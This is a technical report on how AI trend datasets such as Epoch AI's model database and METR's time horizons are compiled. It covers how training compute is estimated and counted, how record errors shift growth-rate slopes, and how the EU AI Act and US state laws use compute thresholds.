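# Data provenance and definitions in AI trend datasets

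## How AI trend datasets are built and how errors reach the trend

AI trend datasets record facts about AI models and their developers, such as training compute, model size, release date, test scores and developer revenue. Researchers use these datasets to estimate growth rates, forecasters extrapolate those rates, and some regulators have set legal thresholds in the same units. Many of the entries are estimates. A developer may publish a figure, publish only part of the information needed to calculate it, or publish nothing. When a developer publishes nothing, the compilers rely on press reports or comparisons with other models. A figure's provenance is the documented path from its first source to the dataset, including every estimate made along the way. Readers need it to tell whether a figure was measured or guessed.

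Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, though sources differ on which stages of training to include. Chip makers state the speed of their hardware in FLOP per second, which is a rate and is easily confused with FLOP, a count of operations.

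### The main datasets

Most work on training compute starts from the models database of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. The database began as the data for a single paper on compute trends, and Epoch AI now adds to it through a weekly automated search, literature reviews and suggestions from individuals. By Epoch AI's count, it has 3,731 records, one per model. Nearly all have a publication date and 64% have a parameter count, but only 38% have a figure for training compute, so the compute trend uses a minority of the records.

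Epoch AI's companies database is much smaller, with 11 companies and 74 revenue reports. Each revenue record has an as-of date (the day the figure describes) and a report date (the day its source came out). The figures come from company disclosures, executives' statements and the press, and Epoch AI warns users not to treat single data points as completely reliable. For benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, Epoch AI lists scores from its own runs alongside scores from outside leaderboards. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests used in a composite index that covers 264 models.

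METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. It calculates these time horizons from models' success on more than a hundred software tasks and publishes them in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In May 2026 METR added a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

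Some well-known publications collect little of this data themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of a yearly survey from a Stanford University institute, takes its model counts and its charts of parameters and compute from Epoch AI's database as it stood on 12 February 2026. Epoch AI keeps adding old models as well as new ones, so two editions of the survey can print different counts for the same past year even if both are free of mistakes. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its values from METR. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, and anyone who had copied the values in February would have kept the wrong ones until they next updated their copy.

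Two publications can also agree because they reuse the same source. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public data behind AI forecasts, traced 52 of 71 quantitative events to one measurement programme. Only seven systems in the audit had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon, which is very little evidence of how one depends on the other. The audit also found no METR time horizon for any of its 35 open-weight (publicly downloadable) systems. This must be due to how the audit selected or matched its systems, because METR's update log includes several open-weight models, among them DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

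### One record from source to forecast and law

Epoch AI illustrates the fields of its database with Llama 2-70B, a well-documented language model that Meta released in July 2023. Meta's paper reports the chip-hours used to train the Llama 2 family, including 1,720,320 for the 70B model. Epoch AI multiplied the 70B model's hours by the chip's peak speed, about 312 trillion operations a second, and by a utilisation of 40%, since chips in a large training run never work at their peak. This gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. A separate calculation from the model's 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The two estimates differ by about 9%, which is close for this field.

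The same record lists utilisation as 0.4192, not 0.40. Using 0.4192 in the chip-hours calculation gives 8.1 × 10²³, which is between the two estimates. Someone appears to have chosen a middle value for the compute and then calculated the utilisation from it. This doesn't harm the compute figure, but a researcher who treated 0.4192 as a measurement of how efficiently Meta ran its chips would be using a number derived from Epoch AI's compute estimate.

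Each record also has a confidence label. Llama 2-70B is labeled "Confident", which in Epoch AI's *Estimation* means a 90% chance that the true value lies within a factor of 3. The factor is 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative". GPT-4 is labeled "Speculative" because its compute figure depends on second-hand reports, from which Epoch AI could only roughly estimate the training time and hardware.

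The database's figures are then used in charts. Llama 2-70B and GPT-4 are both among the "notable" models that Stanford HAI uses for its compute charts, one of which labels GPT-4 by name. Epoch AI marks Speculative points on its own graph with a small question mark, while Stanford HAI explains in a footnote that Epoch AI estimates compute when developers do not report it. Other users filter the records first. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) kept only the Confident records before fitting a growth line, which meant including Llama 2-70B and excluding GPT-4. The same database can therefore produce different trends depending on which records are kept, even when everyone accepts its values.

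Forecasters then extrapolate the trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as a standard method and cites two trends, frontier training compute growing four to five times a year and METR's time horizon doubling about every seven months. Cotra (2026) gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so the trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of December. Cotra, who has since joined METR, raised the median guess to 24 hours in case the recent, faster growth was real, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

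By early March, METR had estimated the time horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the January forecast much too conservative. The estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from roughly the level at the start of the year to well above the top of the forecast range. Cotra did not take the estimate literally because METR had few very long tasks and the human completion times for those were more often guessed than measured, a weakness in the source data that also affected the forecast.

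A record can also determine the answer to a legal question. Epoch AI keeps a separate list of models above 10²³ FLOP partly because some AI regulations use that threshold. The estimate for Llama 2-70B is about eight times the threshold, so the model would still be above it if the estimate were too high by a factor of 3. A model with the same confidence label but an estimate of 2 × 10²³ FLOP could be on either side of the threshold.

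### Growth rates as slopes

Training compute and time horizons grow by multiplication, and on an ordinary chart the newest values would flatten everything before them. Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal distances. If a quantity starts at C₀ and grows by a factor g each year, then after t years

C(t) = C₀ × gᵗ

log C(t) = log C₀ + t × log g

The second equation describes a straight line whose slope is log g. To estimate a growth rate, researchers take the logarithm of every record, fit a straight line against release date, and convert the slope back into a yearly factor. The usual way to fit the line is ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line:

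slope = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here tᵢ is the date of a record, yᵢ is the logarithm of its value, and the bars mark averages. The doubling time is log 2 / log g, so growth of 4x a year means doubling every six months.

Small differences in the yearly growth factor compound quickly. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval from 4x to 6x. Over four years, growth of 4x a year multiplies compute by 256, while 6x a year multiplies it by 1,296. Published growth rates can also measure different quantities. Stanford HAI's figure of 3.3x a year since 2022 is for the world's total stock of AI computing capacity, although Stanford HAI describes it as the computing power behind notable models. It does not conflict with Epoch AI's figure, which is for single training runs.

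### Constant and changing errors

A constant error multiplies every record by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, this shifts every point by the same distance and leaves the slope of the trend line unchanged. A changing error grows or shrinks over time, which changes the slope. Suppose a quantity truly grows 4x a year for four years, and a dataset has one record per year.

| | True values | Every record tripled | Last record doubled |
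|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Year 1 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Year 2 | 16 | 48 | 16 |
| Year 3 | 64 | 192 | 64 |
| Year 4 | 256 | 768 | 512 |
| Yearly growth from first and last record | 4x | 4x | 4.8x |
| Yearly growth by least squares | 4x | 4x | 4.6x |

If every value in a dataset is three times too high, the estimated growth rate is still correct, so a researcher who only needs the pace of progress is unaffected. The error matters to a regulator with a fixed threshold. At growth of 4x a year, the data will show models crossing that threshold log 3 / log 4 = 0.79 years too early, or about 9.5 months. The same calculation converts Epoch AI's confidence labels into time. An error of a factor of 10 corresponds to about 20 months, and a factor of 31 to about two and a half years.

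Now suppose that the first four records are right and the last is twice too high, perhaps because its source used a wider definition that included a stage of training the others left out. The first and last records now imply growth by a factor of 512 in four years, or about 4.8x a year. Extending that line for another four years gives a forecast that is four times too high, although the only faulty record was off by a factor of two. Least squares gives 4.6x a year because it also uses the three middle records, and a longer series would reduce the effect further. The same error in the year 2 record would not have changed the least-squares slope, because that record sits at the average date. The newest records have the most leverage on the slope, and for closed models they are often the least documented. The 2026 audit found no compute estimate for any of the closed 2026 releases it had selected.

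METR's data contain a nearly constant error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human completion times behind the horizons would affect the results. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test one bias without more data from METR. If stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, the newest models' horizons would be too low, and the measured growth would be too slow.

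A change of method can also alter the slope. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite and moved to new evaluation software, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied yearly growth from about 4.6x to 6.9x. The models themselves had not changed, although the comparison is imperfect because METR had re-measured fewer models under the new method and the two sets do not overlap completely.

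Missing records can distort a trend, just as wrong ones can. The parameter counts in Stanford HAI's charts rise steeply until 2022 and then stay near 1 trillion for three years. Stanford HAI thinks the plateau understates real growth, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing the parameter counts of several of their largest models.

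## Training compute: what is counted and how it is estimated

The two standard ways to estimate training compute are to multiply the number of chips by their running time and speed, and to count the arithmetic operations that the training requires. Epoch AI's *Records*, the page that defines the fields of its database, therefore has two compute figures for Llama 2-70B. Both methods come from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as *AI and Compute*. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues later compiled compute figures for 123 systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022).

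When a developer publishes a figure for total training compute, Epoch AI records that figure. Otherwise, it counts the operations used in training if it can, because estimating compute from the hardware usually involves guessing how much of the chips' capacity the training used.

### Counting the operations

A language model processes a token mainly by multiplying a list of numbers by large tables of parameters. The chip multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running total, which takes two floating-point operations (FLOP). The forward pass, in which the model turns its input into a prediction, therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters.

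Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. The chips calculate two things for every layer of the model: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The layer before needs the second result for its own calculation. Each of the two costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4N FLOP per token. For D training tokens, the total is

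C ≈ (2N + 4N) × D = 6ND

D includes repeats, so training on the same text twice doubles D. In a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that the formula can usually leave out the compute used to update the parameters, because developers make only one update for each large batch of examples.

The formula leaves out part of the work of attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on other tokens in the text. Attention compares tokens in pairs, and these comparisons use no parameters. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives a fuller count for a standard layer. If h is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token (the model's width) and s is the number of tokens in a training sequence, the forward pass takes

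24h² + 4sh = 24h² × (1 + s/6h)

The common estimate of training compute, 6ND, allows six FLOP per parameter per training token, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. It omits the part of attention's computation that grows with sequence length. In a standard transformer of width h trained on sequences of s tokens, a forward pass takes about 24h² + 4sh FLOP per token in each layer. The layer has about 12h² parameters, so 6ND counts the first term, at two FLOP per parameter, and omits the second, which is s/(6h) times as large. With a width of 8,192 and sequences of 4,096 tokens, the omitted part is 8% of the counted part. With sequences of 131,072 tokens, it is 2.7 times as large as the counted part. Developers usually save such long sequences for a short final stage, which limits the effect on the total.

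*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss language model, estimates training compute with a script that adds up the main operations instead of using the 6ND shortcut. For the 70-billion-parameter version, with sequences of 4,096 tokens, the script gives 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so 6ND would give 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The script's figure is 7% higher, roughly the difference expected from including attention.

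The shortcut of doubling the parameter count fails for convolutional networks, an older design for images, because they apply the same parameters at many positions in an image. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) lists 1.42 billion operations for one forward pass of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters, so the shortcut gives 0.12 billion operations, which is about 12 times too low. Epoch AI's general rule therefore uses the number of connections in the network instead of the number of parameters. The two numbers are nearly the same in transformers, the design behind current language models.

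### Multiplying chips by time

The hardware method uses four quantities:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Epoch AI demonstrates it with ImageGPT, a model from 2020 that generates pictures. OpenAI had stated that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one Nvidia V100 chip for 2,500 days. Epoch AI's calculation is

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

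Only the chip-days come from OpenAI. Epoch AI assumed that a large company in 2020 would have trained with 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion operations a second, and then assumed 30% utilisation. With 32-bit numbers the chip's peak is only about 16 trillion, so if the run used that format, the estimate would be about eight times too high. Utilisation matters much less, because Epoch AI puts the typical range for large training runs at 30% to 50%, and moving from one end to the other changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7.

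Utilisation is still the input that compilers most often have to guess. Only 63 of the database's records, about 2%, include it. OpenAI assumed 33% for most of its 2018 estimates. Epoch AI's 2022 article collected widely varying figures, including 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google language model. Assuming a fixed value can distort the estimated trend if real utilisation improves. Suppose that compute grows 4x a year for four years while utilisation doubles over the whole period. A compiler who assumes constant utilisation will estimate growth of only about 3.4x a year.

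Utilisation can also be measured in two ways, with or without recomputed operations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. The chips then perform about 8ND operations instead of 6ND, although the extra work does not change the resulting model. The Megatron-LM paper estimates that 1,024 A100 chips, each sustaining 140 trillion operations a second, could train GPT-3 in 34 days. Multiplying those numbers gives 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, while 6ND gives 3.15 × 10²³ for the same model and data.

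Epoch AI has separate fields for model FLOP utilisation, which excludes repeated work, and hardware FLOP utilisation, which includes it. The 2022 article cites the Megatron-LM paper for utilisation of 43% to 52%, but those values include the repeated forward pass. Without it they would be about 32% to 39%, so using the higher range to estimate a similar run's training compute would overstate it by a third.

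When a model's documentation allows both methods, the results tend to be close. OpenAI's two estimates for AlexNet differ by 7%. For an automated search for network designs, the hardware estimate is 1.4 times the count. Epoch AI compared several models and found no gap larger than a factor of 1.7. However, all of these models are well documented, and the method is needed most where documentation is poor.

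No single utilisation rate suits every architecture. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, timed convolutional layers that required the same number of operations and found that some took much longer than others. On a newer chip, the running times also jumped and oscillated as the layers changed size.

### The 2017 Transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer as a translation system. They trained the larger of their two main models on eight Nvidia P100 chips for 3.5 days, and estimated its compute from the hardware:

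8 chips × 302,400 seconds × 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP per second = 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

"Attention Is All You Need" gives the P100 chip's sustained speed as 9.5 trillion floating-point operations per second. Nvidia rated the chip's peak speed at between 9.3 and 10.6 trillion, depending on the version, so the paper's compute estimate in effect assumes that the chips worked at or near their peak for the whole training run.

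Epoch AI uses the same model as its worked example of operation counting and gets 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a third of the paper's figure. It calculates that a forward pass takes 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token: 2.6 million for each of the 18 attention blocks, 17 million for each of the 12 feed-forward blocks, and 61 million for the final layer, which turns the result into a choice of word. It then triples this to include the backward pass and multiplies by 25,000 tokens per batch and 300,000 batches.

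The attention figure is wrong. Epoch AI's formula needs the width of the input to each attention block, and the example uses 64. In the paper, 64 is the width of the smaller lists that each of the block's 16 parallel parts produces. The input itself has the model's full width of 1,024. With that value, an attention block takes

2 × 16 × (1,024 × 192 + 20 × 128 + 64 × 1,024) = 8.5 million FLOP per token

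instead of 2.6 million. The forward pass rises to 4.15 × 10⁸ FLOP and the total to 9.3 × 10¹⁸, about a third more than Epoch AI's figure. The same mistake is in Epoch AI's 2022 article, from which the documentation appears to have copied the example.

Epoch AI checked its reading of the architecture by calculating the number of parameters from the same inputs. It got 2.1 × 10⁸, which agrees with the 213 million in the paper. But the check contains a second mistake that hides the first. Epoch AI counted three tables for converting between tokens and numbers (one for the input, one for the output so far, and one in the final layer), while Vaswani and colleagues state that the model uses a single table for all three purposes. Epoch AI also assumed a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, while the English-German model had about 37,000.

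| Millions of parameters | Epoch AI's check | Architecture in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 18 attention blocks | 22 | 75 |
| 12 feed-forward blocks | 101 | 101 |
| Token tables | 92 (three tables) | 38 (one shared table) |
| Total | 215 | 214 |

The narrow input removes 53 million parameters from the attention blocks, and the smaller vocabulary removes another 7 million. The two surplus tables add 61 million. *HAT* (2020), a paper on efficient translation models, independently supports the corrected column. It lists the large Transformer at 176 million parameters, the total for the attention and feed-forward blocks without any token table.

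The 6ND shortcut gives nearly the same result as the corrected count, but only if D is the number of token pairs, each with one source token and one translated token. Each batch held about 25,000 tokens of source text and 25,000 of translation. The source tokens pass through one half of the model and the translated tokens through the other, so each pair uses the whole model once. With 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion pairs, 6ND gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Counting all 15 billion tokens individually would give 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is close to the paper's hardware figure and might seem to confirm it.

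The corrected count is 41% of the paper's hardware figure of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Utilisation of about 40%, the rate Epoch AI suggested in its 2022 article for networks other than large language models, would therefore explain the difference. OpenAI's 2018 list gives the equivalent of 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the same paper, which is one third of the hardware figure and so fits OpenAI's usual assumption of 33% utilisation. OpenAI's figure is also within about 10% of Epoch AI's faulty count, so comparing the two would not have exposed the mistake.

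The choice of compute figure affects research on how quickly algorithms improve. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) compares the large Transformer with GNMT, a Google translation system from 2016. It uses Vaswani and colleagues' figures for training compute, which are 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for GNMT and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the Transformer. According to the paper, the Transformer reached GNMT's quality 68% of the way through training, which gives a ninefold gain in efficiency within a year.

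The two compute figures imply different levels of hardware utilisation. For the K80 chips used to train GNMT, Vaswani and colleagues used 2.8 trillion operations a second, which matches 33% utilisation of OpenAI's peak speed for that chip. For the P100, they used close to the full peak. With the corrected count for the Transformer, the gain is about 22-fold.

The same paper's best-known translation result is a 61-fold gain over Seq2Seq, a system from 2014. The paper divides 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for Seq2Seq by a fifth of the smaller Transformer's 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, another figure that assumes nearly full utilisation. Counting the smaller Transformer's operations with 6ND gives about 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and raises the gain to roughly 200-fold. Also using OpenAI's own operation count for Seq2Seq, 7.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, lowers the gain to 37-fold. The larger Seq2Seq figure probably covers the five networks that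 the 2014 system combined for its best result.

### What counts as one operation

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplication followed by addition, and chips can perform the pair as one instruction. Chip makers count the pair as two operations when they state peak speeds. Epoch AI, OpenAI, and Desislavov and colleagues also count two, but some software for measuring models counts one.

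The unit is easy to misread because some figures count multiply-add pairs and others count each multiplication and addition separately. OpenAI's calculation for AlexNet starts from "0.75 GFLOPS", which means 0.75 billion multiply-add pairs, and then multiplies by two. Desislavov and colleagues give 1.42 billion, which is close to OpenAI's doubled figure. Failing to double the first number, or doubling the second, produces an error of a factor of two. Barba Roque and Cruz found a similar error in the study they tried to replicate, where the published formula multiplied by two but the accompanying code did not.

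Using the same convention for every record would not affect the growth rate, but mixing the two conventions can, especially if older records follow one and newer records the other.

Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever its number format, and for some older models it counts operations on whole numbers instead of floating-point operations. OpenAI's 2018 chart also counted operations equally across formats, according to its caption, as reproduced by AI Impacts. But chips can process 16-bit numbers faster than 32-bit ones, eight times faster on the V100. A developer who switches to a shorter format can therefore report far more FLOP from the same chips in the same time, although each operation is less precise. Some of the historical growth in training compute came from this switch.

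An earlier version of the database, from when the institute was called Epoch, did not track number formats. Epoch AI now fills in the format with the help of a language model, which made mistakes on 4% of 192 test records.

Older sources often use the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, which is exactly 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI's caption rounds this to about 10²⁰, and converting with the rounded value gives a result 16% too high.

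### Which stages of training count

Developers of language models first pretrain a base model on a large body of text. They then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples, and many add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Epoch AI defines training compute as the compute used for pretraining plus fine-tuning. If a model is built on someone else's base model, Epoch AI includes the compute used to train that base model. Laws that set compute thresholds have their own rules about which stages to include.

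A compute figure that includes the base model's pretraining shows how much compute went into a model's abilities, but adding up such figures would count one pretraining run ten times if ten models were built on the same base. Including this compute also makes the figure harder to check against the number of chips multiplied by the training time. Epoch AI's field for training time leaves out the time spent on a previously published base model, so the multiplication covers only the later stages and can fall far short of the recorded compute. In principle, the separate field for fine-tuning compute solves both problems, but 709 records name a base model and only 260 have a fine-tuning figure.

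Epoch AI treats a training stage as fine-tuning if the developer calls it that or clearly reuses a pretrained model in a separate phase. Epoch AI could therefore record the same work differently if two companies call it by different names.

Reinforcement learning needs its own formula. The model first generates its attempts, which takes only forward passes, and then trains on some or all of them:

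C ≈ 2N × tokens generated + 6N × tokens used for training

If the developer trains on every generated token, the compute used is 8N per token, a third more than in pretraining. Discarded attempts still use 2N per token. The usual 6ND calculation, where D is the number of pretraining tokens, leaves out all of this compute.

DeepSeek-R1 is one of the few reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) whose developer has published how much compute the reasoning training used. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 147,000 chip-hours. Of these, 101,000 went to R1-Zero (a preliminary model trained by reinforcement learning alone), 5,000 to preparing data, and 41,000 to R1 itself. Training the base model, DeepSeek-V3, had taken 2.79 million hours on the same type of chip, so the reasoning training added about 5%.

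Other definitions give very different totals for the same model. R1-Zero was a separate model, but DeepSeek used some of its output as training examples for R1. Without R1-Zero's hours, the increase is less than 2%. A record that excluded inherited compute and covered only the 147,000 later hours would show about a twentieth of the full total. Reinforcement learning's share of FLOP is probably somewhat smaller than its share of hours, since generating text tends to use chips less efficiently than pretraining does.

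Omitting 5% of training compute hardly affects a trend, but the omitted share can grow. Suppose total training compute grows 4x a year for two years, while reinforcement learning's share rises from almost nothing to half. A dataset that counts only pretraining would show growth of 2.8x a year, which would look like a slowdown even though developers had only moved compute to another stage.

Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, raises the same issue. Epoch AI's definition of training compute lists pretraining, fine-tuning and inherited base models, but not the compute used to generate data. Generating the data can take more compute than training on it. A teacher model with M parameters needs about 2M FLOP to generate each token, and a student with N parameters needs about 6N FLOP to train on it. If the teacher is ten times the size of the student, generating the text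 takes about 3.3 times as much compute as training on it once. Counting all of that compute toward one model would be excessive if the developer used the same text for several, and there is no agreed way to divide it among them.

Developers also spend compute on experiments and failed runs. Epoch AI's 2022 article recommends leaving out the trial versions that come before the final model, partly because developers seldom report them. Most entries in OpenAI's 2018 list cover a single model, but the entry for neural architecture search, a method that automatically tries out network designs, includes the training of all 12,800 networks in the search. This is defensible because the search was the result that the researchers were presenting.

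The hardware method can accidentally include failed work if the developer reports chip-hours for the whole project. Operation counting excludes failed work because it starts from the tokens that the final model saw. The better method depends on the purpose. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimated the emissions from training more than 5,000 public models, for which failed runs matter as much as successful ones. Its formula multiplies the basic training time by a factor for restarts, debugging and warm-up.

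Sometimes two sources give compute figures for different versions of the same system. OpenAI estimated that Google used 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP to train the version of its 2016 translation system that it put into service. To get this figure, OpenAI took the chip time of the research version and multiplied by about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100, to allow for the much larger training set. Vaswani and colleagues list the research version at 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one fiftieth as much.

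### Estimates from benchmark scores

For many closed models, outsiders know neither the architecture nor the hardware, but they can see test scores. Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from those. It collects models with known compute and known scores, and for each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of compute. It then reads the curve backwards. For a score S between 0 and 1, a simple version of the curve and its inverse are

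S = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

x = m + (1/k) × ln(S / (1 − S))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which models score 50%, and k is the steepness of the curve. Epoch AI combines the results from many benchmarks, tests the method by holding back some of the scores, and adjusts the estimate if it knows something about the developer's resources.

The method works best in the middle of the curve. With a steepness of 2, an increase in score from 50% to 55% raises the compute estimate by 26%, while an increase from 90% to 95% multiplies it by 2.4. A few badly worded questions on a nearly solved test can therefore change the estimate more than a serious mistake in utilisation would.

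A larger problem is that newer training methods get better scores from the same compute. If a model's developer has become three times as efficient as the developers of the comparison models, a curve fitted to those models will overestimate the compute threefold. To estimate the compute of leading 2024 models, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. This reduces the error but requires judging the efficiency of models whose training is secret. If the comparison models fall further behind the frontier in efficiency each year, the error grows and compute appears to grow faster than it does.

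Compute estimates based on benchmark scores can't be used to study how scores depend on compute. Suppose a closed model scores 80% and the curve assigns it 10²⁵ FLOP. On a chart of scores against compute, the model will sit exactly on the curve, whatever its true compute was. A researcher who includes many such models will find a very regular relationship that the estimation method produced. The estimates would also distort a study of algorithmic progress, because the method counts any gain in efficiency as extra compute. Epoch AI warns against both the circular comparison and its cause, and it records the estimation method for nearly every compute figure so that users can exclude these estimates.

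### Confidence bands

Epoch AI's confidence labels, which correspond to uncertainty factors of 3, 10 and about 31, depend on how many inputs the estimator had to assume. A figure is Confident if the developer reported it or reported everything needed to calculate it. It can also be Confident if utilisation is the only unknown, since the usual range of 30% to 50% is well within a factor of 3.

Doubt about the number format can lower a record's confidence rating to Likely. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported training for one week on one V100 but did not report the format, so the compute estimate is uncertain by about a factor of 4. A Speculative estimate rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported inputs, as the GPT-4 estimate does.

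Each record has one label for its compute, parameter count and dataset size, set by the least certain of the three. A model with an exactly known parameter count can therefore be labeled Speculative because of its compute, and a researcher who studies only model size would lose good data by filtering on the label. The numerical bands are newer than the three labels, which Epoch's guide from early 2024 defined only by the kind of assumptions behind an estimate.

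The published figures for the large Transformer show how wide these bands are in practice. Epoch AI's mistake in the attention blocks changed the total by a factor of 1.3, well inside the Confident band. Its count differs from the paper's hardware figure by a factor of 3.3, slightly outside the band, even though the model's architecture, chips and training time are all public.

A trend line can be much more precise than the records behind it. If errors are normally distributed on a log scale, a 90% interval of a factor of 3 corresponds to a standard deviation of about a factor of 2. With 50 such records spread evenly over five years, independent errors of that size would give the yearly growth factor a standard error of about 7%. With 50 Speculative records, it would be about 23%. But errors are independent only if the compilers made a fresh judgement for each record. If they used the same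 wrong utilisation for every closed model, or left reinforcement learning out of all the newest ones, adding more records of the same kind would narrow the calculated uncertainty without making the estimated growth rate more accurate.

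## Training compute in law

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use training compute to identify the AI models that need the most oversight. The laws differ in which stages of training they count, and none exactly matches the definition in Epoch AI's database. A model can therefore have several valid compute figures, some above a legal threshold and some below it.

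### The thresholds in December 2026

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

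The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. They apply it to models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus regulation, which has applied since 27 July. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments, lists no change to the 10²⁵ threshold. It dates the Commission's guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, although the Commission's text is dated 18 July 2025. Either the firm mistook the year or the Commission reissued the guidelines, but the 10²³ figure is the same.

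The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ threshold without new legislation. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) noted, so the threshold still appears to be 10²⁵.

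California and New York both set the training compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law in September 2025. New York's will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states place the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Most of California's requirements apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

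New York changed its definition before the law took effect. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original version also required a compute cost above $100 million and covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model (trained on the larger model's knowledge or output) if their compute cost more than $5 million. The definition Wiley quotes from the final version, signed in March 2026, includes neither provision.

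### Which stages count

Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, extends the count of training compute to activities meant to improve a model before its release, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines make this a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities.

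Under the rule, training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, even data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. But developers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell such data from other public text.

The guidelines' annex on compute does not name reinforcement learning, but the general rule clearly covers the updates to the model's parameters. It should also cover the attempts that the model generates during training, including discarded ones, since these resemble private synthetic data. Developers may leave out the training of separate reward models, which score those attempts, as well as safety tests, exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data.

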